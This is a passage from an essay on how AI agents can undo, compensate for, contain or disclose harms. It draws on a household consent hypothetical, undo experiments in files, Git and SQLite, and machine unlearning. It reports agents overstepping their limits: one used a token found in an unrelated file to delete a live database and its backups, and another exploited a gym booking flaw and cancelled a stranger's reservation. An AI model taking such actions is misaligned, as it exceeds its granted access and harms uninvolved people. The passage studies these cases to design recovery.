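| Contain | No further loss | A list of who has received what, and a way to reach them | The advert comes down |
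| Tell | What she needs to know to protect herself | A log of what the agent did | A message that 150 letters are gone and that strangers may have her number |

Each remedy gives Bea back less than the one above it, so the agent should use the highest one available for each effect. But it should act first wherever delay would make things worse, whichever remedy that calls for. It should take the advert down before carrying any boxes, because more strangers will see her number the longer it stays up. If the buyer can still cancel, the agent should tell her promptly, before the cancellation window closes.

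### Preparing to restore

A saved copy helps only if it is recent enough. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, some web pages saved a draft after every change. After someone closed the tab and opened the address again, the final text came back in all three browsers. When a page had saved only the first change, only that change came back.

The copy must also be somewhere the agent cannot destroy it. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports a case described by Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS. A coding agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete both a live database and its backups. Anyone who could delete the database could also delete the backups. According to Wang and colleagues, the company had the token for managing web domains, but it could also be used to delete the live system.

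Sometimes keeping a copy would defeat the purpose of the action. If Bea wants the letters destroyed so that nobody can ever read them, scanning them first would break the agreement. The agent can offer to scan them, but it needs her permission.

The agent may also need Bea's permission to put things back. If she writes "don't touch my things", the agent has no clear authority to carry her boxes back to the shelf, although that is probably what she wants. It can avoid this problem by asking at the start, "If you change your mind, may I put them back?" The designer also has to check the agent's rewards, because some impact penalties reduce an agent's reward when it returns a box.

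### Making good a loss

The agent cannot reverse the sale of the chair by itself, but it can carry out a second transaction that makes up for the first. Database designers call this a compensating transaction. They use it in sagas, which are long jobs in which each step takes effect immediately, so nobody can cancel the whole job with one command. Each step in a saga has its own compensating transaction. If the job fails partway through, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

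Suppose the agent moves Bea's boxes to the hall, puts a housemate's suitcase on the empty shelf and then advertises the chair. To undo the job, it takes down the advert, removes the suitcase and returns the boxes. The reverse order matters because the boxes will not fit until the suitcase is out.

Chang and Geng brought this idea to AI agents in 2025 with SagaLLM, which Waghmare and Sufi describe as applying transactional compensation and persistent context to multi-agent planning. Persistent context is useful because an agent can compensate for a step only if it still has a record of it.

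A compensating action, such as a refund, can leave some consequences of the original action in place. Waghmare and Sufi created and then deleted tables in SQLite, a small database program. Deleting an ordinary table returned the database to its earlier state, but deleting a table that numbered its own rows left an empty internal table behind. This is harmless for most purposes, but it means that deleting the table compensates for creating it without reversing it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want the cost of compensation, and anything it may leave behind, to be stated in advance.

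Under their definition, the party making the call decides whether the remaining difference is acceptable. That works when people use an agent on their own files. When Bea withdraws consent, she should decide, because the loss is hers. The agent may treat £40 as a fair equivalent for her chair, but she may have kept it because her grandmother used to sit in it.

A saga also fails for the letters, since no second transaction makes up for shredding them. Each step takes effect immediately, so other people can start to rely on a change before anyone tries to undo it.

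### Undoing a change that others have built on

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to other people's work when an agent's change is undone. In their file experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some runs a second writer changed it afterwards. They compared three methods:

- Whole-file restoration puts back the saved copy whatever has happened since.
- Guarded restoration puts it back only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
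- Three-way merging uses the saved copy to take out the agent's edit while keeping other changes.

They tried each method in four situations, with four versions of the file that differed in their characters and line endings. That gave 48 observations, and the four versions always agreed:

| Situation | Whole-file restoration | Guarded restoration | Three-way merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
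| Later edit to another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Later edit to the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| No saved copy available | The agent's edit never goes ahead | The agent's edit never goes ahead | The agent's edit never goes ahead |

Merging was the only method that removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's, and it did so only when the two edits were in different places. When they overlapped, the careful methods left the file for a person to resolve. This protects the later work but keeps the agent's edit in place.

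A further 32 observations covered SQLite and Git, a program that records successive versions of a project's files. Waghmare and Sufi ran 16 scenarios with two texts each, and a complete repeat gave the same results. The scenarios in which someone else had worked after the agent were the most informative:

| What the agent did | What someone did later | Method of undoing | Was the agent's change undone? | Did the later work survive? |
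|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded a version in Git | Recorded another version | Remove the newest version | No | No |
| Recorded a version in Git | Recorded another version | Check first for later versions | No | Yes |
| Created a table | Added a row to it | Delete the table | Yes | No |
| Created a table | Added a row to it | Check first for later rows | No | Yes |
| Changed a row | Changed a different row | Put the old value back if the row is as the agent left it | Yes | Yes |
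| Changed a row | Changed the same row | Put the old value back if the row is as the agent left it | No | Yes |

In the Git case, the command removed the other person's version from the project's current history and left the agent's version in place, although the other person's file was still on the disk. In the deleted-table case, the database matched its starting state exactly, but someone's new row was gone. A test that only compared the database with its starting state would have scored this as a perfect recovery.

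Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery needs two checks, one that the mistaken change is gone and another that later legitimate work has survived. Restoring the starting state fails the second check whenever there is later work, because the starting state did not contain it. The agent should therefore aim to remove its own change from the present state.

Undoing an action can also go wrong when nobody else is involved. If the agent made a commit during a Git merge, the documented undo command restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was unfinished. The project's registry had classed the tool as restorable, which was ordinarily true but not during a merge.

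Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose problems, so the results don't show how common such losses are. In every case, the second writer had finished before the undoing began, so the tests could not detect failures that might occur when two people change a file at the same moment.

### When restoring Bea's shelf would harm a housemate

In the storeroom, the same conflict can arise between people. Suppose Leo, a housemate, has parked a pram where Bea's boxes used to stand. If the agent restores the earlier arrangement, it will put the pram in the yard, where the rain will ruin it. Leo has not agreed to that, so the damage counts towards his harm limit.

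Bea has a claim too, since each further day that her boxes stay in the hall now counts towards her own limit. Let both ceilings be 20 units. Suppose the boxes in the hall harm her by 2 units a day and ruining the pram would harm Leo by 30. With these invented figures, the options are:

| Option | Counts towards Bea's limit | Counts towards Leo's limit | May the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the boxes and put the pram in the rain | 0 | 30 | No |
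| Leave the boxes in the hall | 2 a day | 0 | For up to ten days |
| Put the boxes on another dry shelf | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Return the boxes after Leo agrees to move the pram | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The agent should first look for an arrangement that suits both of them, as the merge did for edits in different paragraphs. If Bea dislikes the other shelf, the agent can ask Leo to move the pram. If he refuses, the agent leaves the pram where it is and uses the ten days to get the housemates to settle the matter.

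The agent should not simply choose the option with the least total harm, because Leo's refusal would then make no difference if the pram were cheap enough. How he came to use the space also matters. If he knew that Bea wanted her shelf back and parked the pram there to stop her, he has a much weaker complaint when someone wheels it out. That still doesn't give the agent a reason to ruin it.

Sometimes every option will take someone over a limit. If the hall floods and the pram is in the only dry place, either the boxes or the pram will get wet. The limits alone can't settle this, so the agent should ask someone with authority over the storeroom. If there is no time to ask, it should choose the harm that is easiest to repair, such as wet saucepans rather than wet photographs.

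If the agent had instead moved the boxes after Bea withdrew consent, it would have wronged her, and she would have a stronger claim to get her shelf back. But Leo did nothing to cause that wrong, and his limit still applies. Whoever runs the agent should pay for a solution, such as storage for the pram.

### The stranger on the waiting list

Leo could refuse, but in a case that news outlets reported in August 2026, an agent harmed someone whose consent it had never asked for. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that an Australian man called Andrew asked his AI assistant to get him into a morning gym class. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on a person's accounts. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking software and booked him in months further ahead than the gym allowed.

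Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent tried cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through, moving Andrew up to third. When he asked the agent to undo this, it replied, "bad news — I can't add them back." According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent said the person would have to rejoin the list themselves.

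The outlets all rely on one report by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation but differ on details. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says Andrew took first place, but the agent's own message, which other outlets quote, puts him third.

None of the four remedies worked well for the person who lost the place:

- **Restore.** The agent knew who had been first, but it could only remove people from the list. It had treated the cancellation as a test without checking that it could reverse it. It could have asked Andrew whether to try the idea on his own place.
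- **Compensate.** If Andrew gave up his place, the other member would gain very little. On a list of 20, someone who rejoins at the back is 20th, and Andrew's departure makes them 19th.
- **Contain.** The agent promised not to touch anyone else's place, and Andrew had it write an email to the software provider about the flaw. This might protect other members, but it does nothing for the one who had already lost a place.
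- **Tell.** IBTimes UK notes that nothing in the account suggests that anyone told the member why the booking had disappeared.

The member's place on the waiting list would also get harder to restore with time. Once the next person on the list had taken a free spot in the class, putting the member back at the top would no longer be enough. Someone else who had also done nothing wrong would have to give up a spot.

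Andrew's request to undo the cancellation withdrew only his own instruction. The member had never consented to anything, so the whole loss counts towards the member's harm limit. Wang and colleagues observe that agents usually handle disclosure, consent and repair through the interface, which the people harmed often cannot access.

Developers' published documents seldom explain what a third party affected by an agent's action could do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Thirty clearly discussed effects on third parties, but only two clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action. One clearly described a way for people to challenge an action, and it was general work on AI design, not a description of a working agent. One person did most of the coding of the documents. Companies may also have procedures that they haven't published, but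 these are little use to outsiders who don't know about them.

The paper suggests that affected people need to know which action involved them, what authority the agent claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to ask for a correction, but may not need the agent's full log. The gym member could have used that information to ask the staff for the place back while it was still free. Before cancelling anything, the agent could have found out who could put a member back on the list.

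### Personal data in a trained model

Some effects spread so widely that withdrawing consent does little to undo them. Suppose Bea lets a company train a language model on scans of her letters and later withdraws consent. The company can delete the scans, but training has already adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and no set of weights contains only her letters.

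*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) uses the term "temporality problem" for the fact that people consent at a particular moment but the effects of their data continue. The paper gives three reasons why withdrawing consent can't end those effects at a single moment. First, the data continue to influence the model's answers. Second, developers build new versions from the old model, often without access to the original data, so they may not know whose consent they need. Third, other developers may train new models on the first model's output.

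The company could restore the earlier state by going back to a version of the model saved before it learned from Bea's letters. This is another whole-file restoration, and it would erase everything the model had learned since, including from people who still consent. The company could instead retrain the model without the letters, but Pistilli and Trevelin regard this as expensive and slow, and warn that the letters may still have some influence.

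France's data protection authority recommends that developers who still have their training data retrain their models periodically, so that people can have their data erased or corrected. Developers need not do so where it would be disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin question whether the benefit justifies the money and energy, especially for open-source models with no business behind them.

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model from scratch. One method, SISA, splits the training data into parts called shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. If Bea's letters are all in one of 20 equal shards, the company needs to retrain only the model for that shard, which is at most about a twentieth of the work. This is more like merging than whole-file restoration, because the other models don't change. But the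 company has to split the data before training, and if Bea's letters are spread over all 20 shards, it may have to retrain every model.

In July 2025, Pistilli and Trevelin called these methods promising but hard to run on a large scale. Even perfect unlearning would not remove text that a model had already produced and people had copied elsewhere, just as taking down the advert for Bea's chair doesn't make anyone forget her number.

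Containment is therefore more realistic than restoration for most trained models. The company can keep the letters out of future training and try to block answers that repeat them, but such blocks may not last. Wang and colleagues describe a German journalist whom Microsoft's Copilot falsely identified as the culprit in crimes he had reported on. The false result disappeared for three days and then came back.

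A company that asks for Bea's letters should tell her this before she agrees. "You can withdraw at any time" is misleading if withdrawal only stops future training. An accurate notice would say which uses she can end, how long that takes and what will remain in the model.

### Is compensation owed for an act that was permitted?

The 150 letters that the agent shredded before Wednesday evening are a different problem. Bea now regrets agreeing to the shredding, but the agent broke no limit. She might still ask the housemate who wanted the shelf to pay her something.

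The case against payment begins with Chwang's account of consent, on which Bea gave up any claim to compensation when she agreed. If she could claim 60 units whenever she changed her mind, her permission would be much less useful to anyone who relied on it. The housemate would be paying for a decision that was Bea's to make. Bea would also have a reason to exaggerate her regret, and nobody could easily check whether she had.

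But people sometimes owe compensation even when they have done nothing wrong. If someone fleeing a mob tramples the flowers on Bethany's lawn, it seems fair that he should pay for them. Bea might also say that she agreed to let the agent shred the letters, but not to bear the whole loss if shredding them turned out to be a mistake. The housemate gained a shelf from her decision, so he could at least share that gain.

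The comparison with Bethany is weaker than it looks, because Bethany had no say in whether the man crossed her lawn, whereas Bea could have refused. Bea's other argument depends on what she and her housemate had agreed. A customer can't return a sweater bought in a sale just because the shop profits from the sale, but can return it if the shop offered refunds. Without a similar promise, Bea is probably owed nothing for the letters, although a decent housemate might offer to help her look for copies.

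A promise made in advance would be fairer to both of them. Suppose the housemate offers to pay Bea 60 units if she later regrets the shredding. The promise would make him cautious, just as a penalty for the risk of withdrawal would. At a 20% chance of regret, he would expect to pay more than the shelf is worth, so he would do better to suggest keeping the letters in a drawer. If she has reread the letters and is almost sure she wants them shredded, he can afford to make the promise. They could agree on a smaller sum or a deadline to discourage false claims of regret.

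This argument against compensation applies only if Bea's permission was valid and still in force. She has a much better claim if the agent hid a letter it had found in the bundle, if it kept her from learning that she could withdraw, or if the shredder started after she had withdrawn. In those cases, she did not accept the loss she suffered. The person who runs the agent should normally pay, because the agent has no money and the housemate may not have known what the agent was doing.

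The agent must not use compensation to get around Bea's refusal. If it could shred the remaining 150 letters against her wishes and then send her a cheque, her harm limit would become what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule, and anyone with enough money could override her. Compensation is for losses that have already happened, and the agent can still avoid this one by leaving the letters where they are.
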